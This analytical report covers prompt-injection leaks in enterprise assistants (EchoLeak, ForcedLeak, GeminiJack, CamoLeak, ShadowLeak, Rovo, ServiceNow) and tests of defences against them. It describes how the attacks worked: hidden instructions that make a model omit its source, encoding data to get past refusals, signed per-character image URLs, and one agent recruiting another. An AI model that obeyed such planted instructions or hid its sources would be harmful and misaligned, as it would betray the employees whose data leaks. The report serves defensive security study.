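Willison calls the Teams service an open redirect, a page that sends the browser on to another address. Ravia had ruled out redirects for images, and describes a service that makes the second request itself. The difference affects the remedy because a browser can enforce a policy only on its own requests. Microsoft therefore had to take the service off the list of permitted sites or stop it from contacting arbitrary addresses. The Bard attack had also gone through a service on a permitted site, in that case a Google service.

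### The missing source

Copilot normally names the emails and files behind an answer, which gives an employee a chance to notice a stranger's message among them. This safeguard fails if the model follows an instruction in a source not to name it. Aim's email contained such an instruction, written as if to a human reader and citing compliance reasons, and Copilot left the email out of its list of sources. According to Reddy and Gujral, the employee would have seen nothing more suspicious than a broken link or image.

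Naming the email would have given the employee something to report and investigators a place to start, but it would not have prevented the leak, because the browser loads the image as soon as the answer appears. The search software records what it retrieves, so it could show the employee that list without relying on the model.

Microsoft had several layers of defence, and Aim got past them one at a time. Suppose an attacker needs 100 attempts on average to beat each of three controls. An attacker who has to beat all three at once, and can see only whether the whole attack worked, needs an average of 100³, or one million, attempts. An attacker who can see which control stopped each attempt needs about 300. Aim had that information because it could see in its own tests whether a link survived the filter and whether the browser blocked an image. Aim's chief technology officer, Adir Gruss, told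 Goldman that the team spent about three months reverse engineering Copilot. An attacker who could get an account for testing could do the same.

### Scope violation

Aim's term "scope violation" refers to the user's missing consent. In EchoLeak, one item in the prompt determined what the model did with another without the user's agreement. If the purchasing manager asks Copilot to compare a supplier's offer with the current contract, she agrees to let it use the two together, but not to let it follow instructions in the supplier's email about where to send the contract. Goldman's article instead explains the term as tricking a model into going beyond the data it is authorised to handle, which doesn't fit EchoLeak because Copilot was allowed to read both the email and the company documents.

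Ravia argues that "prompt injection" is too broad a term to guide the design of defences, and compares it to buffer overflow, a family of memory errors. Once programmers singled out one type, the stack overflow, they could build a specific protection against it, called a stack canary. Similarly, a defence for assistants might look for outside text that refers to data beyond itself, which Ravia calls the main "red flag" in the email.

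Willison did not think that the pattern was new or needed its own name, since models have never been able to take account of where their input came from. "Scope violation" adds little to "confused deputy" as a description of the attack, but it is more useful as a rule about data, because a program can record that a passage came from outside and that a document is internal. It has the same difficulty as the XPIA classifier when used as a test of wording, because a supplier who writes "please check this against our last invoice" also refers to data outside the email. Aim also had a commercial interest in the term, since Ravia's report recommends Aim's own guardrails against scope violations.

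Ravia compares the model to a setuid program, which runs with its owner's rights. The standard example is the command for changing a password, which edits the password file for ordinary users who may not edit it themselves. In this comparison, the email is the caller and the company data is the protected file.

The password command can block attempts to change someone else's password because it does one narrow job and the operating system identifies the user who called it. Copilot, by contrast, accepts almost any request in ordinary language, and its model cannot reliably identify text that came from a stranger. Gruss traced the flaw to agents handling trusted and untrusted data in the same "thought process". He thought a lasting fix would need either models that better separate instructions from data or mandatory controls in the applications around them.

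### Five months to a fix

Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft reserved the CVE number on 9 April and attempted a first fix that month. In May it found further related problems, and then completed the fix on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Aim waited for the completed fix before publishing its findings on 11 June, the same day Microsoft published its advisory.

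Gruss told Goldman that five months was on the "(very) high side" for such a flaw, and said this was partly because it took time to find the right Microsoft teams and explain the problem to them. Reddy and Gujral write that Microsoft issued emergency patches, which is hard to reconcile with these dates. Microsoft had taken about as long to deal with Rehberger's earlier attack, from February to July 2024 according to Rehberger's *Trust No AI* (2024).

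Microsoft told Goldman that it had updated its products and was adding further layers of defence, but described neither. Reddy and Gujral write, without citing a source, that Copilot now strips the overlooked link notation and embedded images from outside content, and that Microsoft reportedly added options to keep outside messages out of some answers.

Microsoft said the flaw had not affected any customers, and Aim knew of no victims. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency entered "none" for exploitation three days after the disclosure, and the GCVE (2025) vulnerability database still showed this in November 2026. A victim would have had trouble noticing the attack, because the employee saw no sign of the email and the browser contacted only a Microsoft address. Microsoft ran both Copilot and Teams, so it was much better placed to look for past attacks, but its statement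 did not explain how it had checked. Ravia thought any organisation using Copilot had very likely been at risk, and knew of no administrator setting that would have prevented the attack.

### Two severity scores and a disputed label

Microsoft rated EchoLeak 9.3 out of 10 (critical). The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) rated it 7.5 (high) on 10 July, according to the change history in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Command Injection Vulnerability* (2025). Both used version 3.1 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which turns answers to a fixed set of questions into a number. They agreed that an attacker could easily exploit the flaw over a network, without an account or any action by the victim, and that it could expose a great deal of confidential data.

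They disagreed on two questions. Microsoft judged that the attack could alter data to a limited extent, while NVD judged that it could not alter any. Microsoft also answered "changed" for scope, which in this system means that a flaw in one component affects resources under a different security authority. NVD answered "unchanged". The exploitability part of the score is 3.9 in both cases, and the impact part is 4.7 for Microsoft and 3.6 for NVD. When scope is unchanged, the formula adds the two parts:

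3.6 + 3.9 = 7.5.

When scope has changed, it also multiplies the sum by 1.08 and rounds up:

1.08 × (4.7 + 3.9) ≈ 9.3.

If NVD had changed only its scope rating, its score would have been 8.6, so scope accounts for 1.1 of the 1.8 points between the two scores. Neither record includes reasons for the ratings.

The scoring system's "scope" is older than Aim's term and means something different, but the disagreement resembles the one over whether EchoLeak was privilege escalation. Reddy and Gujral call it "full privilege escalation", while McHugh treats it mainly as abuse of access that Copilot already had. Microsoft listed EchoLeak as information disclosure, although it has a separate category for elevation of privilege. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) uses "privilege escalation" to mean jailbreaking, but Ravia does not describe Aim's email having to overcome any refusal by the model.

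The attacker also gained less than the word "full" suggests. They got no account and no lasting access to the company's systems, and could not open a file of their choice. The leak was limited to what Copilot had already loaded, although Goldman describes Copilot as digging through internal files for the attacker. The loaded data could still be a lot, since the attack also worked in conversations with several questions. "Privilege escalation" describes the change in the outsider's position reasonably well, but it explains little about what went wrong inside Copilot, whose permissions never changed.

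### Was it the first?

Aim's broadest claim was that EchoLeak was the first known zero-click AI vulnerability. A narrower claim was that it was the first in a widely used product that required no specific user behaviour and did not restrict which data could leak. The report's wording also differs between versions. In June 2025, Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* quoted it as calling EchoLeak "a novel practical attack", but the version now on the website of the security company Cato Networks has "the first practical attack".

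Earlier attacks had already used most of the parts:

| Attack | How the instructions arrived | What the victim did | What leaked in the demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat, 2023 | On a web page | Discussed the page with the chatbot | A summary of the page and a secret printed on it |
| Google Bard, 2023 | In a shared document | Brought the document into the chat | The first 20 words of the conversation |
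| Microsoft 365 Copilot, 2024 | In an email or shared document | Asked about it, then clicked a link | Other emails |
| Slack AI, 2024 | In a public channel, from a member of the workspace | Asked a related question, then clicked a link | A key from a private channel |
| EchoLeak, 2025 | In an email from anyone | Asked a related question | Data from Copilot's context |

The broadest claim is wrong if "zero-click" means that the victim only has to use the assistant normally, because the image leak in Bing Chat met that standard two years earlier. Embrace The Red also used the term "zero click" in 2023 for Bard's automatic image loading, and Willison described EchoLeak as an extended variant of leaks already seen in a dozen products. These cases don't contradict the narrower claim. In the Bing Chat and Bard attacks, the victim had to direct the chatbot to the attacker's page or document, and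 the 2024 attacks on Copilot and Slack AI needed a click. EchoLeak combined an email from a stranger, retrieval triggered by an ordinary question, and an automatic leak.

Before this email, an outsider had already taken control of Microsoft 365 Copilot without an employee's account. Zenity Labs describes a demonstration in which an employee asked Copilot for a supplier's bank details and an attacker's text made Copilot give false ones. The company could have lost money this way without any data leaving it.

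Reddy and Gujral go further than Aim, writing that prompt injection was largely considered theoretical before EchoLeak, with no confirmed breaches in the real world. Researchers had already made several commercial products leak data by then, and EchoLeak has no confirmed victims either. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, classifies EchoLeak as a flaw observed in a real system, one level below a confirmed attack or compromise, which seems fair given the evidence.

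### Defences that nobody tested

Reddy and Gujral also assess which defences would have stopped EchoLeak. They rate eight measures against five steps of the attack and against the zero-click leak as a whole:

| Defence | Marked as blocking | Marked as failing against |
|---|---|---|
| Tagging outside text in the prompt | Scope violation, classifier bypass | Zero-click leak |
| Using only internal sources by default | Scope violation, link-filter bypass | Zero-click leak |
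| Allowing only approved formatting in answers | Scope violation, classifier bypass, link-filter bypass | Automatic image loading, zero-click leak |
| Lists of allowed or banned addresses | Link-filter bypass, forwarding through a permitted site, zero-click leak | Automatic image loading |
| Strict content security policy | Automatic image loading, forwarding through a permitted site, zero-click leak | None |
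| Loading images only through a server that checks for a valid signature | Automatic image loading, forwarding through a permitted site, zero-click leak | None |
| Human approval for outside content | All steps except forwarding through a permitted site, and the zero-click leak | None |
| Monitoring outgoing data | None | Zero-click leak |

Reddy and Gujral call this mapping theoretical in the caption and describe what each defence is "expected" to do, but in the text they write that a tick means full coverage "in our tests". They state in the limitations section that they did not reproduce the attack or run any experiments, and worked only from public information. The ratings are therefore their judgement, and a company should not use them as evidence that a product is safe.

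Some of the ratings are also doubtful. Reddy and Gujral rate a strict content security policy as preventing data from passing through a permitted site, and they recommend permitting only the vendor's own sites. Teams is one of Microsoft's own sites, so the policy would have worked only if it excluded the Teams service that forwarded requests.

They describe tagging as a hard separation between trusted and untrusted text. In practice, it is close to delimiting, the simplest form of Spotlighting. Hines and colleagues had advised against delimiting because an attacker can imitate the markers.

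Reddy and Gujral's rating for internal sources contradicts their own argument. In their table, this defence fails against the zero-click leak, but they write that EchoLeak "fails by design" if Copilot never uses emails from unknown senders to answer questions about internal projects. The written argument is more convincing, because an email that never enters the prompt cannot instruct the model. But the answer to the purchasing manager's question about a supplier's contract may depend on both the contract and the supplier's latest emails. Reddy and Gujral would let her include outside mail by asking for it, but that would put the supplier's email and the contract back in the same prompt.

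## The same weakness in other companies' assistants, 2025 and 2026

EchoLeak relied on mistakes specific to Microsoft, such as a link filter that missed some notations and a Teams service that would contact any web address. But in June and July 2025, researchers also notified Google, GitHub, OpenAI and Salesforce of leaks in their assistants, and later that year a researcher described how a ticket could make ServiceNow's agents act against the company using them. These assistants had different controls, so comparing the attacks helps separate their shared fault from the errors specific to each product.

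### Three image leaks

Salesforce stores companies' customer records, and its Agentforce platform lets companies build AI agents that work with those records. Companies can also put a Salesforce form on their websites to collect contact details, for example from conference visitors. Noma Security, a startup that sells protection for AI agents, found that an outsider could write instructions for the agent in this form. According to SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft*, the instructions took effect when an employee asked Agentforce to process the entry. The agent then collected email addresses from the customer records and included them in the URL of a request to a remote server. In *ForcedLeak*, Willison (2025) calls this a classic image leak.

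Salesforce's content security policy should have blocked the image, but its list of permitted sites included a domain whose registration Salesforce had let expire. Anyone could have registered the domain, for about $5 according to The Hacker News (2025), and received the data at an address the browser would accept. Noma reported the flaw on 28 July 2025. Salesforce took back the domain and told Salesforce Ben that it had released patches to stop agents from sending output to untrusted addresses. The patches alone would not have been enough, because the expired domain still counted as trusted.

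Noma also found a leak, which it named GeminiJack, in Gemini Enterprise, Google's assistant for searching a company's email, calendars and documents. Noma reported the leak the day it was found in June 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data*. The attacker sent an email or calendar invitation, or shared a document, containing instructions for Gemini, and an employee's routine search brought it into the prompt. The instructions were to run another search, such as one for the sales department's emails, and put the results into an image address. Unlike in EchoLeak, the attacker chose what to look up, so anything the employee could search was at risk.

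Noma's researcher told TechNadu (*New AI-Native Threat*) that the browser loaded the image because Google did not filter the HTML in Gemini's answers. Google fixed the flaw by November 2025. Noma's blog post said the fix addressed the core problem of confusing instructions with content, but Sasi Levi, who leads Noma's security research, told SC Media (*Google addresses ‘GeminiJack’ exploit affecting Gemini Enterprise*) that Google had not disclosed how the fix worked. Blocking the image would also have stopped Noma's demonstration, so the fact that the demonstration no longer works does not show that Google solved the harder problem of separating instructions from content.

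GitHub, the Microsoft-owned service where programmers store and share code, had a stronger defence. Its assistant, Copilot Chat, answers questions about a project and can read any private code the user can. Legit Security's *CamoLeak* describes instructions hidden in a pull request, a proposed change to a project's code. GitHub lets people include comments that the page does not display, but Copilot Chat read them. When another user asked about the pull request, the assistant searched that user's private code for cloud access keys and leaked what it found. In another test, it leaked the description of an undisclosed security flaw.

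GitHub's content security policy allowed images only from GitHub's own domains. A GitHub server fetched images from other sites, but only if their addresses carried a valid cryptographic signature. The model could not produce that signature, so it could not invent a working address containing stolen data. Reddy and Gujral had rated this kind of defence as fully effective against automatic image leaks.

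Legit's researcher got past it by obtaining signed addresses in advance, one for each letter and symbol. Copilot Chat then displayed the matching images in the order that spelled out the data, which took one request per character. Every address was valid and none contained a secret, so checking each address separately could not reveal the leak. OpenAI's address check has the same gap. GitHub had fixed the flaw by 14 August 2025, when it had turned off all images in Copilot Chat.

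### Requests from the provider's servers

In these image leaks, the employee's browser sends the data. The browser can enforce a policy on the request, and the company's network monitoring might detect it. Neither safeguard applies if the assistant itself opens web pages from its provider's servers.

ChatGPT's Deep Research mode works this way. OpenAI launched it in February 2025 for tasks that take 5 to 30 minutes of reading and browsing, and users can connect it to Gmail and other services. The security company Radware found a leak in it that required only an email and an ordinary request. Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes the attack:

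1. The attacker sends an email that appears to concern a company restructuring. Its instructions can be in tiny or white text that the employee does not see.
2. The employee asks Deep Research to go through the day's emails for information about hiring a new employee.
3. The agent reads the attacker's message and a genuine message from the personnel department that contains someone's name and home address.
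4. The agent opens a page on the attacker's server, with the name and home address included in the web address.

The agent did not ask for approval, and nothing on the screen showed that data had left.

Radware's first attempts failed. The model rejected a direct instruction to send out personal data and a version presented as the user's own request. When Radware gave it a suspicious web address, the agent searched for information about it instead of opening it. Later versions of the email sometimes got the agent to open the address, but often without the data.

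The version of the email that worked told the agent to encode the personal data first, claiming that this would keep it secure. Radware reports that this succeeded every time in repeated tests, though it does not say how many it ran. Radware, working from outside OpenAI, infers that the model encoded the data before passing the request to the software that runs tools, so that software received only a harmless-looking string. ChatGPT showed parts of its reasoning, which helped Radware see what had stopped each attempt and revise the email. Aim Labs had similar feedback when it tested Copilot's filters one by one.

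The data stolen in ShadowLeak doesn't pass through employees' laptops or web traffic, which a company can monitor. Deep Research retrieves the emails from Gmail through OpenAI's servers and sends the data to the attacker from those same servers. The company can still inspect incoming email, and Radware suggests removing hidden text before an agent reads it, but that would not remove instructions written in plain view.

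Sending requests from the provider's servers also gave the attacker a wider choice of destinations. ChatGPT already checked image addresses before a browser loaded them, but Radware observed no comparable restriction on the addresses that Deep Research could open directly, which left another way to send data out. OpenAI's later limit on which addresses ChatGPT can freely open would cover this route too.

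Radware reported ShadowLeak to OpenAI on 18 June 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August without telling Radware, and acknowledged it on 3 September. Radware's account does not explain the fix. Radware recommends comparing an agent's actions with what the user asked for, and is developing a product to protect agents.

Restricting access to outside sites would not have stopped another leak in ChatGPT. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* reports on research by the security company Check Point. ChatGPT runs code in a container, an isolated environment with no direct internet access. Different accounts' containers could not contact one another, but they could all reach an internal OpenAI service for installing software. Through that service, a container could attach text to an item, and other accounts' containers could read the text.

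The attacker left instructions there and used a prompt or shared conversation to make the victim's ChatGPT look for them. ChatGPT then retrieved data from the victim's Gmail account and left it in the same place for the attacker's account to collect. The data could reach the attacker without leaving OpenAI's systems. OpenAI has since closed this route.

In 2026, researchers found similar problems in Rovo, Atlassian's assistant for its project-management and document software. Administrators could turn off web search for their whole organisation, but Rovo could still use its tool for opening web addresses. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* shows that hidden instructions in an uploaded file could make Rovo use this tool to send project tickets and documents to an attacker. An employee who reopened the chat later would see only the suggestions they had asked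 for. PromptArmor reported the flaw on 23 May and published its findings more than two months later, when the attack still worked and Atlassian had stopped replying.

Varonis Threat Labs published a separate attack on Rovo that August. *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a link that put an attacker's text into the employee's Rovo session. After one click, Rovo could collect company data and use its web research agent to post it publicly. Atlassian fixed this flaw. Because the text arrived through the chat box, a defence that marks retrieved documents as untrusted would not have covered it.

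### One agent recruits another

ServiceNow makes software that companies use to handle internal requests, or tickets, such as a report of a broken laptop. Its Now Assist platform provides agents that sort tickets, update records and carry out other tasks. In 2025, Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni found that someone allowed only to create tickets could use these agents to read other people's tickets. In some tests, he could also make that person an administrator.

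The attack used a feature called agent discovery. By default, ServiceNow grouped agents available through the same chat channel into one team and let them find one another. If an agent could not complete part of a task, a component called the Orchestrator looked for another agent in the team that could.

AppOmni describes a test of two agents that only an administrator could use, with ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection on throughout. The first agent could read and summarise tickets. The second could also create and change records. Costello, using an account with few permissions, created a ticket containing instructions to copy into it the contents of another ticket, which his account could not open. When the administrator asked for help with Costello's ticket, the first agent read the instructions but could not change a record. The Orchestrator then brought in the second agent,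 which opened the protected ticket and copied its contents into Costello's. He could read them there because he owned the ticket.

The agents ran with the rights of the person who had started the conversation, which is also ServiceNow's default. Let *P* be the set of actions the administrator may perform, and *T*ᵢ the actions that agent *i* has tools for. If the first agent works alone, an injection can trigger only actions in *T*₁ ∩ *P*. If it can recruit the rest of its team, the injection can trigger anything in

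(*T*₁ ∪ *T*₂ ∪ … ∪ *T*ₙ) ∩ *P*.

Each new agent on the team can therefore increase what an attacker can do through a ticket, even if the agent that reads tickets never changes. TechRadar's *Second-order prompt injection can turn AI into a malicious insider* describes the attack as agents with low privileges recruiting agents with higher ones, which is accurate if "privileges" means tools. In Costello's test, both agents already had the administrator's rights, and recruiting the second agent made it possible to use those rights to change a record.

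In a further test, Costello made an agent give the administrator role to an account he controlled. This is privilege escalation in the strict sense, because the account gained rights that nobody had meant to grant. An attacker would keep those rights after the conversation ended and could use them without the assistant. EchoLeak, by contrast, gave an outsider data but no new account or role.

ServiceNow told Costello that the agents were behaving as intended, and it updated its documentation. The Hacker News (2025) reports that Costello also said the attack was not a bug in the AI, but called it alarming because it followed from the default settings. Slack had defended its public search in a similar way in 2024.

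ServiceNow customers therefore have to reduce the risk through their own settings. Costello recommended requiring approval for tools that change records or send email, and separating agents into teams with narrow jobs. He found that the attacks worked only when the tools could run without supervision. AppOmni sells a product that monitors these agents.

### Testing the lethal trifecta

Five days after Aim disclosed EchoLeak, Willison presented the lethal trifecta as a general rule: an assistant that combines private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out can leak, and the only reliable prevention is to remove one of the three. The main cases can be used to test this:

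| Assistant and attack | Way in | Access held | Exit route | Control that failed | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salesforce Agentforce, ForcedLeak | Public web form | Customer records | Image request to an expired domain | Content security policy | Domain recovered; output to untrusted addresses blocked |
| Google Gemini Enterprise, GeminiJack | Email, invitation or shared document | Email, calendars and documents | Image request | No filtering of HTML in answers | Fixed by November 2025; method undisclosed |
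| GitHub Copilot Chat, CamoLeak | Hidden comment in a pull request | The user's private code | A series of image requests | Content security policy and signed addresses | Images turned off |
| ChatGPT Deep Research, ShadowLeak | Email | Connected Gmail account | Page request from OpenAI's servers | Model's refusals and checks on the browsing tool | Fixed in August 2025; no details given |
| ServiceNow Now Assist | Ticket from a user with few permissions | Records open to an administrator | The attacker's own ticket | Injection protection | Documentation updated; settings left to customers |
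| Atlassian Rovo, PromptArmor's attack | Uploaded file | Project tickets, documents and connected services | Page request from Rovo's own tool | Setting that disabled web search | None when PromptArmor published |

All six cases fit the rule, though the failed controls have little in common. In each case, someone without authority over the assistant could put text into a prompt, and the model could act on that text while it had access to protected data. Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo told SC Media that GeminiJack was a broader architectural risk and not only one vendor's bug. Constantin (2026) drew a similar conclusion in *AI agent security* after four research teams broke AI agents in different ways within ten days that July.

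EchoLeak was therefore an instance of a common design fault, though it also depended on particular mistakes by Microsoft. The known fixes mostly addressed mistakes of this kind. Salesforce restricted where output could go and GitHub removed images, but neither change stops a model from following a stranger's instructions. Willison thinks the exit route is generally the easiest of the three elements to remove, though the number of possible routes makes this harder. Rovo's tools for searching the web and opening a page, for example, are separate routes.

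These cases are weaker evidence for the claim that any assistant with all three elements will leak. Researchers look for successful attacks and rarely publish failed ones, so the table cannot show how many assistants resisted. Radware's first emails failed against Deep Research, even though it had all three elements. The claim is more convincing if it is limited to attackers who adapt, as Radware did.

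Willison's third element, the ability to communicate externally, also needs to be read broadly. In Costello's main test, the data stayed in the company's ServiceNow system, and in Check Point's test, it could stay inside OpenAI's system. An assistant can leak data if it can write anywhere the attacker can read. A company that blocks every outside address could therefore still leak data through its own ticketing software.

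An attack can do harm without sending protected data to the attacker. The attack that gave Costello's account the administrator role needed only untrusted content and a tool that could change something important. The same was true when Zenity Labs made Copilot give an employee false bank details.

TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* reports another example in Manus, a general-purpose agent that can read a user's Gmail. Manus could detect hidden instructions in an email and warn the user, but when researchers at Salt Labs disguised a short program with an unusual encoding, Manus decoded it and ran it on its server before the warning appeared. The test program was harmless, but an attacker could have used the same method to do damage without first finding a way to send data out. Manus has since fixed the flaw.

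Attackers have also tried to get agents to spend money. According to *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026), the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text intended to make AI agents send cryptocurrency payments. Blocking data leaks would not prevent such a payment, because the attacker's goal is the payment itself.

The trifecta is therefore a good test for data theft but too narrow to cover all damage from prompt injection. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026) describes Meta's Rule of Two as allowing an unsupervised agent only two of Willison's three properties. In that form, the rule would have the same gap.

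### Evidence of real attacks

Researchers carried out the attacks in the table as demonstrations. Evidence about attacks by criminals is harder to interpret, partly because reports often don't distinguish exploitable flaws from actual attacks.

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes lists of common software risks, ranked prompt injection first in its August 2026 list for language-model applications. A vote by practitioners counted for 75% of the ranking, and data on 6,639 incidents from public databases counted for 25%, according to Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection would not have made the top ten on incident data alone.

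OWASP attributes the low count to a "defense effect", in which companies work hard to stop prompt injection and so fewer successful attacks reach the databases. That may be right, but the count would also be low if criminals seldom tried or if victims did not notice. Victims may not have noticed because several of the demonstrated attacks left the employee with a normal-looking answer. The incident data are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

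Help Net Security writes that prompt injection connects most of the incidents in another OWASP report, published in June 2026, and relates to six of OWASP's ten categories of risk for AI agents. But two of the clearest real attacks in the report involved malicious software. In March 2026, attackers placed a backdoor in LiteLLM, a program that many agent systems use to connect to language models. The compromised software was downloaded nearly 47,000 times in the three hours it was available. In another case, someone published fifteen clean versions of a tool for connecting agents to an email service, then added a line of code that sent data out. These attacks show that criminals target the software around agents, but they are not evidence that an injected email has made an enterprise assistant leak data, because malicious code can steal data without prompt injection.

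News coverage can also make a demonstration look like a crime. *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) has a headline that calls the Copilot flaws disclosed in December 2026 a "campaign", but it reports no evidence of real-world abuse. The OECD's *Google GeminiJack AI Vulnerability Exposes Corporate Data* (2025), a page from its AI incident monitor, states in one explanation that no harm had occurred and in another that someone had exploited the flaw to cause direct harm. Anyone counting incidents from such records could get a different total depending on which explanation they used.

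There is better evidence that criminals are attempting prompt injection. The cryptocurrency sites that Zscaler found were live, although that does not show that any agent paid. In August 2026, Underhill reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals were developing tools to attack AI agents this way. It is still unclear how often they succeed against enterprise assistants. If the data leaves through a provider's servers, customers cannot measure this from their own network records.

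## Can detection or training stop injections? Tests from 2024 to 2026

Vendors closed most of these leaks by blocking an exit route, so the models behind the assistants could still follow a stranger's instructions. An injection classifier that caught every attack, or a model that ignored them all, would remove that fault and protect employees from false bank details and deleted files as well as data theft. Neither requires a redesign. A company can add a classifier to an assistant it already uses, a vendor can switch to a better-trained model, and the purchasing manager can still ask about a supplier's emails and contract in the same question.

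Models have also become much harder to attack. When the security company Gray Swan tested Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, attackers with ten attempts succeeded 33.6% of the time, and some rival models did far worse, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives a success rate of 2.0% against Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, with 15 attempts. The two tests may have used different attacks, but attacks on the older Opus 4.8 succeeded 5.5% of the time in the later one, so at least part of the improvement is real. If rates keep falling and stay low against adaptive attackers, companies might not need any other defence.

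### Training a model to rank its sources

Developers use instruction-hierarchy training, which Eric Wallace and colleagues proposed in 2024, to teach models to rank the sources of their instructions. The training examples include conflicts between the developer's text, the user's text and tool output, ranked in that order, and the model learns to follow the higher-ranked source. If the training worked perfectly, an assistant asked to summarise a supplier's email would do so without following any commands in it.

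Ye and colleagues distinguish two ways a trained model might resist an injection. It might recognise that a passage came from a tool, regardless of its wording, or it might recognise a familiar kind of attack, so that an unfamiliar one could get through. They tested this with agents that had to summarise a web page containing a hidden command to upload a private file. Ordinary injections succeeded in 0% to 2% of attempts on every model except one, where the rate was 26%. When the researchers added text that imitated the style of the model's own reasoning, the rates rose to between 56% and 70%.

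A related experiment used harmful requests typed into a chat. Absurd reasoning succeeded about as often as plausible reasoning (60% versus 63%). Removing the imitated style while keeping the argument cut the success rate from 61% to 10%. The models had apparently learned to reject familiar attacks without learning to tell where a passage came from. The newest models attacked were from the GPT-5 family. Developers have since trained on many more kinds of attack, so current models may resist this one.

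Training a model on more attacks also has a drawback. Ye and colleagues point out that a model trained to treat uploads as suspicious will treat the uploads its user wants the same way. The model's judgement of what looks dangerous then starts to replace the user's authority to decide.

### A contest to break an email assistant

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay et al., 2025) describes a public contest to attack a simulated email assistant. A simulated employee asked the assistant to summarise recent emails or answer a question about them. One of the emails came from a contestant, who had to make the assistant send a specified message to a specified address. At the hardest level, the message had to include a profit forecast from another email.

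An attack succeeded only if the assistant's search retrieved the email, the defence failed to flag it, and the assistant sent the right content to the right recipient. Contestants knew which defence they faced. After each submission they learned which of these steps had worked, but they could not see the assistant's reply.

In the main phase, from December 2024 to February 2025, 621 people made 370,724 submissions. About 3,000 (0.8%) succeeded. A follow-up phase in spring 2025 brought the totals to 839 people and 461,640 submissions.

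The low success rate was largely due to the detectors. In the main phase, about 24,400 emails made the assistant send exactly what the contestant wanted, and the detectors flagged about 21,400 of them, or 88%. Avoiding detection also seemed to make attacks weaker. Only 4% of the undetected emails triggered the sending tool, compared with 19% of the detected ones, although some of the undetected emails were probably harmless tests of the filter.

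However, the 0.8% is a share of submissions, and a company facing a determined attacker needs to know how often someone who keeps trying succeeds. The contest tested Spotlighting and three detectors. The first was the injection classifier from Microsoft's Prompt Shields. The second, TaskTracker, looks for changes in a model's internal activations that suggest its task has shifted after reading an email. The third was a general language model prompted to judge whether an email contained an injection.

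| Defence | Teams that eventually succeeded | Average submissions before a team's first success | Attacks detected in a later replay | Harmless emails flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injection classifier | 60% | 89 | 60% | 0.0% |
| Spotlighting | 53% | Not measured | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| TaskTracker | 44% | 159 | 76% | 4.0% |
| Language model as judge | 32% | 506 | 99.4% | 5.0% |
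| All combined | 17% | Not measured | 99.8% | 10.0% |

The team success rates are for the hardest level with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model that had received instruction-hierarchy training. The average submission counts cover all levels and exclude teams that never succeeded, so they understate the difficulty. Even so, most teams that tried to beat Microsoft's classifier at the hardest level succeeded, and 89 attempts is not many for someone who can automate them.

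For the follow-up phase, the organisers strengthened the defences and blocked emails that resembled earlier attacks. Nobody got past the full set of defences protecting GPT-4o-mini. This is the best evidence here for combining detectors, since the contestants knew the defences and could win money by beating them. The organisers changed several defences at once, so the result does not show which change helped most. The phase also lasted only five weeks and left out the two levels that required a search to retrieve the email.

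GPT-4o-mini was hardest to attack when the employee asked about two emails, and easier to attack when the assistant had to read ten. Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest this may reflect a limit of instruction-hierarchy training. Enterprise assistants often read many items to answer one question.

The organisers later replayed contest emails against newer models without the added defences. GPT-5 followed the injected instructions in 22.8% of cases, compared with at most 0.2% on other tests of agents. Those tests used a few attack templates, while many of the contest emails read like ordinary messages between colleagues. A low score on those tests may therefore mean only that the model has learned to recognise the templates.

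### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested twelve published defences against attacks tailored to each. For most of these defences, the original papers had reported attack success rates close to zero. The researchers, who included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, built programs that proposed an attack, measured how well it worked and revised it. They also ran an online contest with more than 500 participants.

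| Approach | Defence | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the prompt | Spotlighting | Above 95% |
| | Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the outside text | Above 95% |
| | RPO, aimed at jailbreaks | 98% |
| Training the model on attacks | Circuit Breakers, aimed at jailbreaks | 100% |
| | StruQ | 100% |
| | Meta SecAlign | 96% |
| Separate detectors | Protect AI, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor | Above 90% for each |
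| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Tests hidden from the attacker | Data Sentinel, which checks whether outside text distracts a model from repeating a secret | Bypassed in every case |
| | MELON, which runs the model again without the user's request and looks for the same tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

Ten of the twelve defences concern prompt injection. As few as 1% of a benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, but nearly all adapted attacks did. Results for Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, varied especially clearly with the test. Its developers reported a 2% success rate for fixed attacks. Replayed emails from the LLMail-Inject contest succeeded 32% of the time, and Nasr and colleagues reached 96% with attacks tailored to the model.

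These results are close to a worst case. The programs that attacked detectors received each detector's confidence score, which showed how close a failed attempt had come. Nasr and colleagues also assumed an attacker with ample computing power and did not try to measure how hard each defence was to break. An outsider sending email to a company would usually know less, unless they could practise on the product first, as Aim Labs did with Copilot.

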